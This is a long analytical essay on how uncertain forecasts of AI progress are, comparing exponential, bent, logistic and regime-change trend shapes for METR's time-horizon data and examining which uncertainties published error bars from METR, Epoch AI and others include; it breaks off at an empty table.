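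Even a long and steady record leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. The price of solar modules had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to forecast it. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Real forecasts would probably have done somewhat worse than those in this test. The researchers decided which technologies were improving by looking at each one's full history, including the years to be forecast. A forecaster at the time could not have excluded the technologies whose progress was about to stall.

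Using a different explanatory variable doesn't seem to avoid these errors. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on experience, in which costs fall as cumulative production grows. In the great majority of cases both were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between two such forecasts is little reason for extra confidence.

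For AI time horizons, the size of lasting shocks is very uncertain. K estimated from the five models is about 1.1 doublings for a year, but 92% of the underlying variance estimate comes from one pair of models. OpenAI's o3 had twice the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and came out only 51 days later. That gap could easily come from a difference between the two companies' models or from measurement error, rather than from a lasting jump. Without that pair, K would be around a third of a doubling.

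Evidence from other technologies suggests a larger K. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. Extending the two curves they fitted to this relationship gives a K of roughly one or two doublings for something improving as fast as METR's time horizons. This is a long extrapolation, because time horizons grow about twice as fast as costs fell for DNA sequencing, their fastest case. It also applies a relationship found in costs to something that is not a cost. If K were one doubling, the range for the 167-hour date would be about 19 months either way, nearly twice the ten months from the five-model line.

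## Uncertainty about the shape of the trend

Both intervals for the five-model line assume that the trend is, and will remain, straight on a logarithmic axis. A random walk allows progress to run ahead of or behind the trend, but its average pace is constant. None of these calculations includes structural uncertainty, the possibility that the assumed functional form (the kind of curve, such as an exponential) is wrong or will stop holding.

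### A probability for each curve

An interval from a fitted line describes

P(date | data, form)

which is the probability of each possible date if the form is known. A forecaster who is unsure of the form needs

P(date | data) = Σ P(form | data) × P(date | data, form)

where the sum runs over every form the forecaster takes seriously. Suppose an exponential trend has a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by the end of 2027, and a trend that levels off below the milestone has none. A forecaster who gives the exponential a probability of 70% and the plateau 30% should then put the chance at 35%. Reporting 50% amounts to being certain of the exponential.

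The weights come from Bayes' rule:

P(form | data) ∝ P(form) × P(data | form)

Here P(form) is the prior, the probability the forecaster gave the form before seeing the data. If two forms make the past data equally likely, the data do not change their relative probabilities.

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) points out that data do not determine a curve outside the range they cover, so extrapolation always needs an extra assumption, most commonly a formula for the whole curve. The paper suggests weaker assumptions, such as that the curve's slope outside the data stays within the range of slopes seen inside. METR's fits to different periods give doubling times from about three months (2024 models only) to 207 days. If the doubling time stays between those two, the time horizon will grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025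 to 167 hours between February 2027 and September 2028. That range spans 19 months before allowing for any random error, even though the assumption rules out both a plateau and a pace faster than any seen so far.

### Different futures from the same past

The five-model example shows that a good fit does little to establish the shape of the trend. The straight line has the form y = a + bx, where y is the horizon in doublings and x is the date. Adding a term cx² bends the line upwards if c is positive and downwards if c is negative. The table compares the straight line, the best-fitting bent line, and a line bent by the same amount in the other direction. R² is the share of the variation in the models' horizons, measured in doublings, that a curve accounts for.

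| Curve through the five models | R² | Horizon on 24 November 2025 | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.986 | 303 minutes | Late December 2027 |
| Bent upwards | 0.991 | 354 minutes | Early April 2027 |
| Bent downwards | 0.974 | 260 minutes | Never (peaks at 29 hours in 2029) |

The upward curve and the straight line differ by at most 0.22 doublings on the five release dates, which is less than the typical scatter of 0.35. By late December 2027 they differ by 2.9 doublings, a factor of more than seven. The 95% interval for c runs from −0.92 to 1.43, and the values for all three curves are well inside it. Nobody expects horizons to peak and then fall, but a curve that flattened out near 29 hours would fit these five models about as well as the downward curve does.

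On Claude Opus 4.6's release date, the upward curve is at 9.2 hours, the straight line at 7.1 and the downward curve at 5.4. METR's estimate for the model, about 12 hours, is closest to the upward curve, but the estimate's wide interval includes all three values.

A logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, is even harder to tell from an exponential in its early years:

horizon = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

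Long before the midpoint t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1, so the logistic is close to an ordinary exponential, ceiling × e^(k(t − t₀)). The logistic falls below this exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. When the horizon is at a tenth of its ceiling, the shortfall is 10%, or 0.15 doublings. The shortfall matches the typical scatter in the example only when the horizon reaches about a fifth of its ceiling. A five-hour horizon in late 2025 would therefore have looked much the same with a 50-hour ceiling as with no ceiling, although with a 50-hour ceiling no model would ever reach 167 hours.

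The bend also depends largely on the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. In the five-model example, lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% removes the upward bend, and correcting for overestimated task lengths could lower the horizon by that much.

### METR's choice of an exponential

Kwa and colleagues compared three curves for their 12 frontier models. The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96 depending on the data and method. A straight line on an ordinary axis and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date, both fitted badly. They decided against fitting curves with more parameters because, with so few models, the extra parameters would be more likely to fit noise than to improve predictions. A double exponential, for example, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well. They also noted that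 without any sign of levelling off, it is essentially impossible to predict when or whether a logistic would plateau.

This is a good reason to choose an exponential as the best single guess, but not to leave other curves out of an interval. An interval should include the uncertainty about a bend that the data can barely measure. Kwa and colleagues accept that a long-term forecast may deserve large uncertainty, but they discuss the causes without quantifying them. The high R² is also weaker evidence than it seems, because horizons grew by a factor of thousands, so almost any curve that rises steadily on a logarithmic axis will account for most of the variation. In the five-model example, even the curve that never reaches 167 hours has an R² above 0.96.

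The same choice comes up in *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. There the two fits were much closer, with an R² of 0.87 for the exponential and 0.82 for the hyperbola. *Think Fast* used the exponential for its confidence interval partly because the hyperbola was unstable in the bootstrap, where small changes in the resampled data greatly shifted its date of infinite horizon. But that instability also suggests that the data constrain a faster-than-exponential trend very little, and an interval based only on the exponential leaves out that uncertainty.

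*How to game the METR plot* makes the more radical objection that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic success curve METR fits to each model. It argues that once that curve is assumed, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. A reply under the piece points out that this depends on when the model arrives. The reply is right about the trend over time, because the success curves contain no dates. If the next model had taken three years to appear, the same score would have fallen far below the trend line.

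Whether a trend counts as exponential also depends on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares time horizons with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Progress looks like a straight line on the index and an explosive curve in hours, but the essay argues that the two graphs show essentially the same thing on different vertical axes. Changing the axis doesn't change a crossing date if the forecaster converts the curve too. But it does change which curve looks simplest, and forecasters tend to extend the simplest one.

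### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, is 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth was already slowing by November. They conclude that a plateau is plausible, though they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

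They also offer an explanation. In a second model, a system's horizon is the product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The forecast combines a base part, which covers abilities that come mainly from more data and larger models, with a reasoning part, which applies only to reasoning models. Each part follows its own logistic curve, with inflection points on 21 November 2024 for the base part and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning part. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as gains from data and model size were diminishing, so total progress still looked exponential. Total progress would level off without another breakthrough of the same size. The forecast matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it.

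Ge and colleagues fitted the single logistic by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises errors in its logarithm. Their choice is a serious weakness because it makes the curve depend almost entirely on the last few models, while the early years, which are the main evidence for an exponential, hardly count. For example, missing o3's horizon of 110 minutes by 10% adds 121 to the sum of squared errors in minutes, but giving GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of two seconds, a thirtyfold error, adds less than 1. The logistic has an average squared error of 27 and METR's exponential 340, but only the logistic was fitted to minimise this measure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters, and that they tested them only on the data used to fit them.

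Newer models are also evidence against the single curve. A logistic reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection around June 2025, when METR's horizons for new models were about two hours, implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same task suite, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 on the enlarged one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the analysis first in a list of plateaus that forecasters announced too early, ahead of official projections that repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off. The post accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but argues that this is no reason to expect the end just when the analysis is made.

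The two-part model is harder to dismiss because it allowed for fast growth until mid-2026. Its weak point is that the theorem meant to support it doesn't cover the version that was fitted. Ge and colleagues prove that a simplified version, a plain product of logistic curves, grows exponentially and then levels off. The doubling rate of such a product can only fall, while that of horizons has, if anything, risen since 2024. The fitted version doesn't have this restriction because its formula adds 1. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as in 2024–2025 also fits badly with a plateau, though it concerns only one developer.

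A later version, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The goal stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that is the claim the evidence supports.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss refitted METR's enlarged data set with four different shapes. He used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. In his model, the test-takers are AI models, and each task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people plus a random deviation, because some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length. Each fit assumes that ability follows one of the four shapes over time. One shape is a straight line,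 which is equivalent to METR's exponential because ability is on a logarithmic scale.

The analysis is Bayesian, so its 95% credible intervals contain the true value with 95% probability if the model and its priors are right. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. All four shapes predict results left out of the fit almost equally well, and their predicted probabilities match the outcomes almost equally closely, but they give very different milestone dates.

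| Shape | Mean date for one month (95% interval) | Mean date for 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
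| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

These dates can be compared with one another, but probably not with the 167-hour dates in the five-model example. A five-hour horizon in November 2025 that doubled every 4.3 months would reach 167 hours in about September 2027, a year before the straight line's mean date. Moss therefore seems to mean a calendar month of about 730 hours.

Each interval in the table is conditional on the data and on an assumed curve shape. The straight line's interval for the 125-year date begins in June 2031, a year after the power law's mean date, although both curves fit the past equally well. If the three shapes that reach the milestones were equally likely, differences between their mean dates would account for about half of the total variance in the one-month date and about 60% in the 125-year date. This calculation excludes the saturating curve because it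 almost never produces a date.

Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date. After the fit, his probabilities for that date had hardly moved from his prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. The data contained some information about other shapes. The power law allowed growth to be either faster or slower than exponential, and its fit did not support slower-than-exponential growth.

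Moss warns that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human task times as known exactly. He also warns that he didn't check how much his results depend on the priors. Kwa objected that Moss had left out METR's older data, which go back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the four shapes to all the data and again found almost no difference in fit. But he noticed a kink around mid-2024 that none of the smooth curves fits well. He doubts that the older models are useful for forecasting, while Kwa thinks they can help rule out shapes. If the kink is real, the older data are evidence that the pace can change, but not much evidence of how the newer trend will bend.

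A tougher test is to withhold the later data when fitting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to models released up to a cutoff and measured each curve's error in predicting models from the next six months, then repeated this with the cutoff moved forward one model at a time. For METR's horizons and two of three other measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the comparison provides no evidence against a plateau. Six months is also much shorter than the two or more years between most forecasts and their milestones.

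### When each doubling gets easier

Some forecasters include a bend in their model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach several milestones, including the "Automated Coder", a system that fully automates coding. Its doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa observed that this parameter alone can move the Automated Coder's predicted date between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on it.

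A simplified version in calendar time shows why the effect is so large. If the next doubling takes T days and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

or simply n × T when r is exactly 1. The table starts from a horizon of five hours with a T of 151 days. Five doublings lead to about 167 hours. Sixteen lead to roughly 160 working years. For comparison, Moss considers 125 years as a possible threshold for the Automated Coder.

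| Each doubling takes | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 16 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9) | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| The same time (r = 1) | 2.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 10% more time (r = 1.1) | 2.5 years | 14.9 years |

A difference that moves the nearer date by less than ten months moves the farther one by more than eleven years. If r were 0.9, the horizon would double infinitely many times within 4.1 years.

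An AI could have an infinite time horizon under this measure. If it completed at least half of the tasks that human experts can do, however long they took, there would be no length at which its success rate fell below 50%. A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligent AI would be a finite system with a finite time horizon. Kwa and colleagues also argue that the horizon could be infinite, and add that such an AI would not have unlimited abilities. The possibility of an infinite horizon is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point if AI ever matches experts at everything, but it doesn't show that the bend starts before 167 hours or how sharp it will be.

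METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) responds to this sensitivity by using a model with 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. Fewer parameters make a model easier to understand and less likely to fit noise, but they don't reduce structural uncertainty, because the simpler model also has to assume a shape for the trend.

The list of shapes under consideration matters as well. Theorists of rapid AI progress often assume that a capability A grows at the rate

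dA/dt = k × Aʳ

where r is now an exponent. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and when it is any larger, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Exponential growth then looks like an unlikely coincidence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the assumed formula is doing most of the work in that conclusion. If the growth rate could also be A × log A, for example, progress would be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

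Even within this one formula, uncertainty about r produces a very long tail of late dates. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) estimates the wait until A becomes infinite as roughly 1 ÷ (ε × g), where ε is the amount by which r exceeds 1 and g is the current growth rate. If ε might be very close to zero, the wait might be extremely long. For one set of probabilities, meant as an illustration and not a forecast of AI, the wait has a median of 17 months, a 15% chance of exceeding five years, a 7% chance of exceeding ten, and an infinite average. Randomness in the growth process itself doesn't have this effect, because the chance of a delay from that source falls much faster as the delay gets longer.

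### When the process changes

A forecaster can also choose the right curve for the past and still be wrong because the process behind the trend later undergoes a lasting change, called a regime change. More models or better measurements from the years already covered would in principle reveal a wrong curve, but they cannot reveal a change that comes after the last data point.

In the five-model example, the line reaches 32 hours at the start of 2027. If the trend continues, it reaches 167 hours in late December 2027. If the pace doubles at the start of 2027, that crossing moves to the end of June 2027, and if the pace halves, it moves to December 2028. The December 2028 date is outside the line's 95% interval, even though the line and its interval are the same in all three cases.

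Kwa and colleagues name several possible causes of such a change:

- **Agency training.** Since 2024, developers have trained models to carry out long sequences of actions by rewarding successful outcomes. More of this could speed up the trend. It could also have been a one-time gain from the easiest improvements, in which case growth will slow once they run out. Kwa and colleagues think a speed-up is more likely.
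- **Compute limits.** The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2. It is unclear whether developers can expand it by many more factors of ten within five years. Kwa and colleagues expect limits to slow the trend somewhat, with better algorithms partly making up for it.
- **Automated AI research.** AI systems that can stand in for research engineers would speed up the development of their successors. Kwa and colleagues think substantial automation is likely once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to one month.

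The last of these is especially awkward for an extrapolation to 167 hours because the change would come in the middle of the forecast period. The causes also push in different directions, so a forecaster can't account for them by moving the central date without also changing the interval.

A good fit to past data is no evidence against a later change that left no trace in that data. A steady trend until 2025 is equally likely whether or not the pace changes in 2027, so P(data | form) in Bayes' rule is the same in both cases. A long, steady record can help only indirectly, by suggesting that lasting changes are rare. Farmer and Lafond found that using up to 16 years of old data improved forecasts of technology costs, which is modest support for that inference.

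Astral Codex Ten turns this kind of reasoning into a number. If a forecaster knows nothing about a trend except that it has lasted a years, a simple rule gives the chance that it lasts at least t more:

chance of lasting t more years = a ÷ (a + t)

If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. This estimate depends heavily on what counts as the last change. If the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 started a new trend, that trend is only about two years old, and the chance that it changes within another two is about 50%. The rule also ignores what people know about compute, algorithms and research automation, so it is a starting point for forecasters who have no better model of what drives progress.

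## What published AI error bars include and leave out

Most published error bars on fitted AI trends cover uncertainty in some or all of the fitted parameters, and very few cover uncertainty about the shape of the trend. Readers can't tell which uncertainties are included from the label "95% confidence interval" alone.

### METR's range for the one-month horizon

METR's range for when AI will reach a 167-hour time horizon has changed between versions of its paper. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gave a central estimate of late 2029, with an 80% confidence interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The current version has a central estimate of mid-2029, probably in large part because it includes o3, whose horizon was about twice that of the best model in the first version. It also gives two different ranges, mid-2028 to mid-2030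 in the summary and mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction. Only the summary's range matches the width of about two years given in the body of the paper.

These are 80% intervals, so they look tighter than the 95% intervals in the earlier examples. If the possible dates are roughly normally distributed, an 80% interval two years wide corresponds to a 95% interval about three years wide.

The interval comes from a sensitivity analysis. Kwa and colleagues randomly altered their data 10,000 times for each row of a chart, refitted the trend each time, and recorded when it reached 167 hours. In each row, a box marks the middle half of those dates and whiskers mark the middle 80%.

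| Row of the chart | What varies between rounds |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Which tasks are in the suite |
| Runs | Which of a model's attempts at each task count |
| Models | Which models enter the fit |
| Weighting and regularization | How much weight groups of similar tasks get, and the strength of a penalty that makes the success curves shallower |
| Baseline noise | The length of every task, multiplied by a random factor drawn from the differences between people's times |
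| Overall | All of the above |
| 2024–2025 only | All of the above, using only models from those two years |

In the first version, the choice of tasks and the variation between runs contributed most of the spread. Those two sources also produce METR's interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. A line that doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 is at about one hour in April 2025, 7.4 doublings earlier. Those doublings would take 3.4 years at 166 days each and 4.9 years at 240, so the line could reach 167 hours anywhere from August 2028 to March 2030. Kwa and colleagues also explain that their range is fairly small because their data make a pace much slower than one doubling every eight months unlikely.

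The rows for models and baseline noise add two sources of error that the doubling-time interval leaves out, but each row includes only the variation that someone thought to include. For example, the regularization row covers penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.2. The modelling mistake that METR fixed in March 2026 was this same penalty, and the fix reduced it to practically zero, which is outside that range. The fix had only a small effect on the date, but readers could not have anticipated it from the chart.

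The baseline-noise row has a similar gap. Each task gets its own random factor, so the overestimates and underestimates largely cancel across 170 tasks. If METR had overestimated the lengths of most of its long tasks, those errors would not cancel. Kwa and colleagues say that systematic biases and alternative methods may affect the forecast more than the sources of noise in the chart.

None of the rows includes the scatter of future models around the line, although the summary describes the result as an interval for a model's release date. The omission hardly matters, since a scatter of half a doubling would widen the range only from 12 months either way to about 13.

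According to its caption, the chart leaves out future changes in the trend and concerns about external validity (whether results on these tasks carry over to real work), which are "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". Kwa and colleagues don't put a number on that majority. If the omitted sources account for more than half of the total variance and are independent of the rest, a full 80% interval would be more than 2.8 years wide. If they account for nine-tenths, it would be more than six years wide.

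Limited external validity alone could move the date outside the published range. Under their main chart, Kwa and colleagues note that even if their measurements are off by a factor of 10, AI agents would still be able to do a large share of week-long software tasks within a decade. That is true, but a factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, or 1.9 years at METR's pace, which would move the central date from mid-2029 to the spring of 2031.

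Only the chart's 2024–2025 row addresses the shape of the trend. If progress continues at the faster pace of those two years, the middle half of the projected dates falls roughly between late 2026 and the end of 2027, before the main 80% range begins in mid-2028. Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in the faster trend because it rests on only seven models. But the choice of which years to fit moves the date more than all of the chart's random changes combined, and the main interval doesn't reflect that choice.

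### Intervals around a single model's score

Some published intervals give the uncertainty for one model and do not directly measure the uncertainty of a trend. METR calculated its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, by bootstrapping, so the interval leaves out errors in the task lengths and the choice of success curve. METR tested alternatives for both and found that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the interval, but the interval is so wide that this is a weak test.

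Several reasonable analysis choices can together move an estimate to the edge of its published interval. When METR used only its private tasks and corrected for noise in task lengths, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from the published 12 hours to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the success curve. Those values are at the lower end of the interval. The noise correction is very rough, though. When METR calibrated it by adding as much noise to the task lengths as they probably already contain, the change in the horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase.

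Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes similar ranges for the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the index's recent pace of about 15 points a year, that interval equals almost six months of progress. The interval describes one model's capability on the index's benchmarks, and turning it into a range for the date of the next milestone requires adding a trend.

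### Intervals around a slope

Forecasts that extend a slope need an interval for a later date, and it is easy to calculate one that contains very little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. It converts its capability scores into time horizons with a formula fitted to METR's data:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × score − 4.58)

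Simple arithmetic reproduces both ends of the interval. GPT-5, the best model at the time, scored 2.65. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. Three years at 0.45 lead to a score of 4.00, which the formula converts into 440 hours, or 2.6 weeks of 168 hours each. Three years at 0.67 lead to 4.66 and 30 weeks. So the interval appears to contain the uncertainty about the slope and nothing else. It treats GPT-5's score as exact, and it treats the conversion as exact too, although the formula comes from models with horizons of a few hours at most and the fit has an R² of 0.85. (The central slope of 0.55 gives only about 8 weeks in this calculation, so the published 17 must come from slightly different inputs.)

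The unit is also easy to misread. A 168-hour week is almost the same length as METR's 167-hour working month, so a horizon of 17 such weeks means about 17 months of human work. A reader would naturally take it to mean about four months.

The same method can date METR's milestone, a horizon of 167 hours, which corresponds to a score of 3.74, or 1.09 units above GPT-5's score. Starting from October 2025, as the forecast does, the trend reaches that score in about September 2027, and the ends of the slope's 95% interval give a range from May 2027 to March 2028. This whole range falls before METR's 80% range, which starts in mid-2028. Both calculations are sound given their assumptions, but they assume different trends, and neither interval accounts for the possibility that the other trend is right.

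*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for the slope of a single straight line. When it fits two lines instead, the slope is 0.35 before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, both outside that interval. If the pace really did change, the interval describes an average of the two periods and doesn't contain the true pace of either. The evidence for a change is far from conclusive, because the same method found a false acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data with a constant pace.

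Most of Epoch AI's later estimates use only the recent pace. The December 2025 edition of its *Machine Learning Trends* gives a slope of 15.5 index points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. Another Epoch AI page dates the faster trend from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and gives 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

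Suppose a milestone is 30 points away. At the current 15.5 points a year, reaching it would take 1.9 years, and the confidence interval for the slope gives a range of 1.7 to 2.3 years. If the gains from reasoning ran out and progress fell back to 6 points a year, it would take five years. Nobody has shown that this will happen, and even if the gains did run out, progress might not return to the slower pace. But the range excludes five years at any usual confidence level, because the calculation assumes that the current slope continues.

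### Intervals around a curve

A more complex curve doesn't necessarily come with a more complete confidence interval. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modelled the history of AI as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave. They fitted this sum to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since the 1950s. In their fit, the current wave grows fastest around 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental innovation. They conclude that a technological singularity, in which AI comprehensively surpasses people, is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

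For the uncertainty, they use this standard error at date x:

standard error = σ × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σxᵢ²)

Here σ is the scatter of the data around the curve. The formula has no extra 1 under the square root, so it gives a confidence interval for the fitted average, not a prediction interval.

The formula has two further problems. One is the denominator, which usually contains squared distances from the average date but here is printed with xᵢ in place of those distances. Some textbooks use xᵢ to mean the distances, so this may only be a matter of notation. But if Jin and colleagues used calendar years as printed, their interval would be almost as narrow in 2040 as in the middle of their data. With the usual formula, it would be two to three times as wide in 2040 as in the middle.

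More seriously, the formula is for a straight line. Three waves require ten parameters: a starting level, and a ceiling, midpoint and speed for each wave. The forecast that the current wave will fade depends on that wave's ceiling and midpoint, but the formula has no term for the uncertainty in either. It also assumes that the waves are the right description. The number of systems could level off while the systems kept improving, so even a perfect interval for the count would be little help in predicting when AI will surpass people.

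### Ranges that include some of the structure

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives its widest range for algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. The central estimate is a sixfold reduction each year, and the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The calculation starts from a simple relationship:

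score = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more computing power, and b measures the quality of its algorithms. Models trained with the same recipe have the same b, so comparing large and small ones gives k. Across three families of Meta models, the analysis finds an average k of 0.168. With that k, b rises by 0.297 a year among the leading models, which means the computing power needed falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

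Each model family gives a different estimate. The LLaMA 2 models imply a fourfold saving, with a 95% interval of 1 to 10. The original LLaMA models imply a fivefold saving (2 to 10), and the LLaMA 3.1 models a twentyfold one (7 to 50). The published range runs from the lowest of these bounds to the highest, so it is not a 95% interval for anything, but it includes the disagreement between families, which an interval from any one family would leave out.

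Much of the range's width comes from one doubtful family, LLaMA 3.1, without which the range would be 1 to 10. The paper treats this estimate as suspect but keeps it for lack of a strong reason to drop it. That seems the better choice, since excluding inconvenient data is an easy way to get a narrow range. The range still leaves out uncertainty in k, because the interval for each family treats k as exact even though each k comes from only four models. All three intervals also assume that better algorithms raise b without changing k, so that the saving is the same for small and large training runs. The paper notes that its data are insufficient to test this assumption.

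The position of the milestone is also uncertain. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) places AI models and groups of people on the same scales and estimates when the best models will overtake each group. On the scale for fluid intelligence, the trend passes the top human groups in 2027 and 2028 "if it stays linear". In four of ten runs, the fitting program settled on a second solution that places the human groups slightly differently, which moves the dates by a few months to several years. An interval computed from only one solution would leave out this uncertainty, even if it accounted for uncertainty in the slope.

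Few forecasters include uncertainty about the shape of the trend in their published range. The AI Futures Project does, through its doubling difficulty growth factor. The forecaster judges which values of that factor are plausible and what time horizon an AI would need to fully automate coding. The resulting distribution of dates is closer to total forecast uncertainty, which is the spread of dates after allowing for error in every part of the forecast, but it depends much less on the data.

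### What each range covers

The table compares the ranges that describe a trend or a date.

| Published range | Parameters | Scatter of new models | Form of the trend | External validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues: date of a 167-hour horizon (80%) | Yes | No | No, but a separate row shows the 2024–2025 trend | No |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*: horizon in October 2028 (95%) | Slope only | No | No | No |
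| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*: algorithmic progress (1 to 50 times a year) | Mostly | No | Only through three values of k | No |
| Epoch AI: index points a year (90%) | Slope only | No | No | No |
| Jin and colleagues: number of AI systems | Partly | No | No | No |
| AI Futures Project: date of automated coding | By judgement | Not separately | By judgement | Partly, by judgement |

Leaving scatter out of a slope's error bar is a problem only when someone uses the slope to predict a score or a date, because the slope itself is not a forecast of any particular model. The empty columns for functional form and external validity matter more, because Kwa and colleagues consider those uncertainties the largest.

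### Why authors publish conditional intervals

All but the last of these are conditional intervals, valid only if some assumption about the trend holds. There are good reasons to publish them.

The comparisons by Moss and Epoch AI showed that the data can't determine the shape of the trend, so any probability a forecaster gives to a plateau or a sudden speed-up comes largely from judgement.

A conditional interval is also reproducible. METR and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* both publish their code, and anyone who runs it on the same data should get practically the same range. Rerunning the code can't settle a disagreement over whether the chance of a plateau is 20% or 50%. Leaving that judgement out also lets readers combine the interval with their own probabilities, which would be much harder if they first had to remove somebody else's guess.

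Kwa and colleagues' reason is more practical: modelling possible changes in the trend is outside the scope of their paper. They mention researcher David Roodman's model of economic growth, which allows for random shocks and for growth that becomes infinite, and warn that such models often have large uncertainties. For future work, they suggest formally testing whether the pace changed in 2024 and using better statistical methods for an overall forecast.

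An obvious objection is that this puts precise numbers on the smaller part of the uncertainty and none on the larger part. "Mid-2028 to mid-2030" is easy to repeat and seems to answer what most people are asking, which is when such an AI will arrive. People therefore repeat the range without the paragraph about compute limits and automated research. Its precision may also make the whole forecast seem better founded than it is.

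Forecasters can reply that they stated the condition, and METR clearly did, so it would be unfair to accuse Kwa and colleagues of hiding anything. The abstract makes the prediction depend on the results carrying over to real software work, and the introduction of the first version calls the extrapolation naive. The summary makes the 80% interval conditional on the trend continuing and carrying over, and the caption says that most of the uncertainty comes from other sources.

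The 80% range assumes that the trend will continue and carry over to real work, and readers can't use it for planning without knowing how likely that is. If a reader thinks there is a 60% chance, then the chance that the milestone falls inside the range is 48%, plus whatever part of the remaining 40% also lands there. If a fifth of it does, the total is 56%. Another reader might start from 30% or 90%. Kwa and colleagues know the data and the tasks better than nearly all of their readers, so they are better qualified to make this estimate, but they leave it to the reader.

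Authors who don't want to assign probabilities to the plausible trends can publish a separate interval for each. Moss did this for his four curves, and METR's 2024–2025 row is a smaller example. Each interval remains reproducible, and a reader who sees two that hardly overlap is unlikely to mistake either for the whole uncertainty. But authors still have to choose which curves to show, and fitting more curves to the same benchmark doesn't address whether its results hold outside it.

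## What happened after the intervals were published

METR's 2025 interval for the doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days. Whether data from the many models released since then agree with that interval depends on which years the comparison covers.

### The long-run slope and the recent pace

In January 2026 METR refitted the trend over three periods, with both its original tasks and its enlarged suite.

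| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
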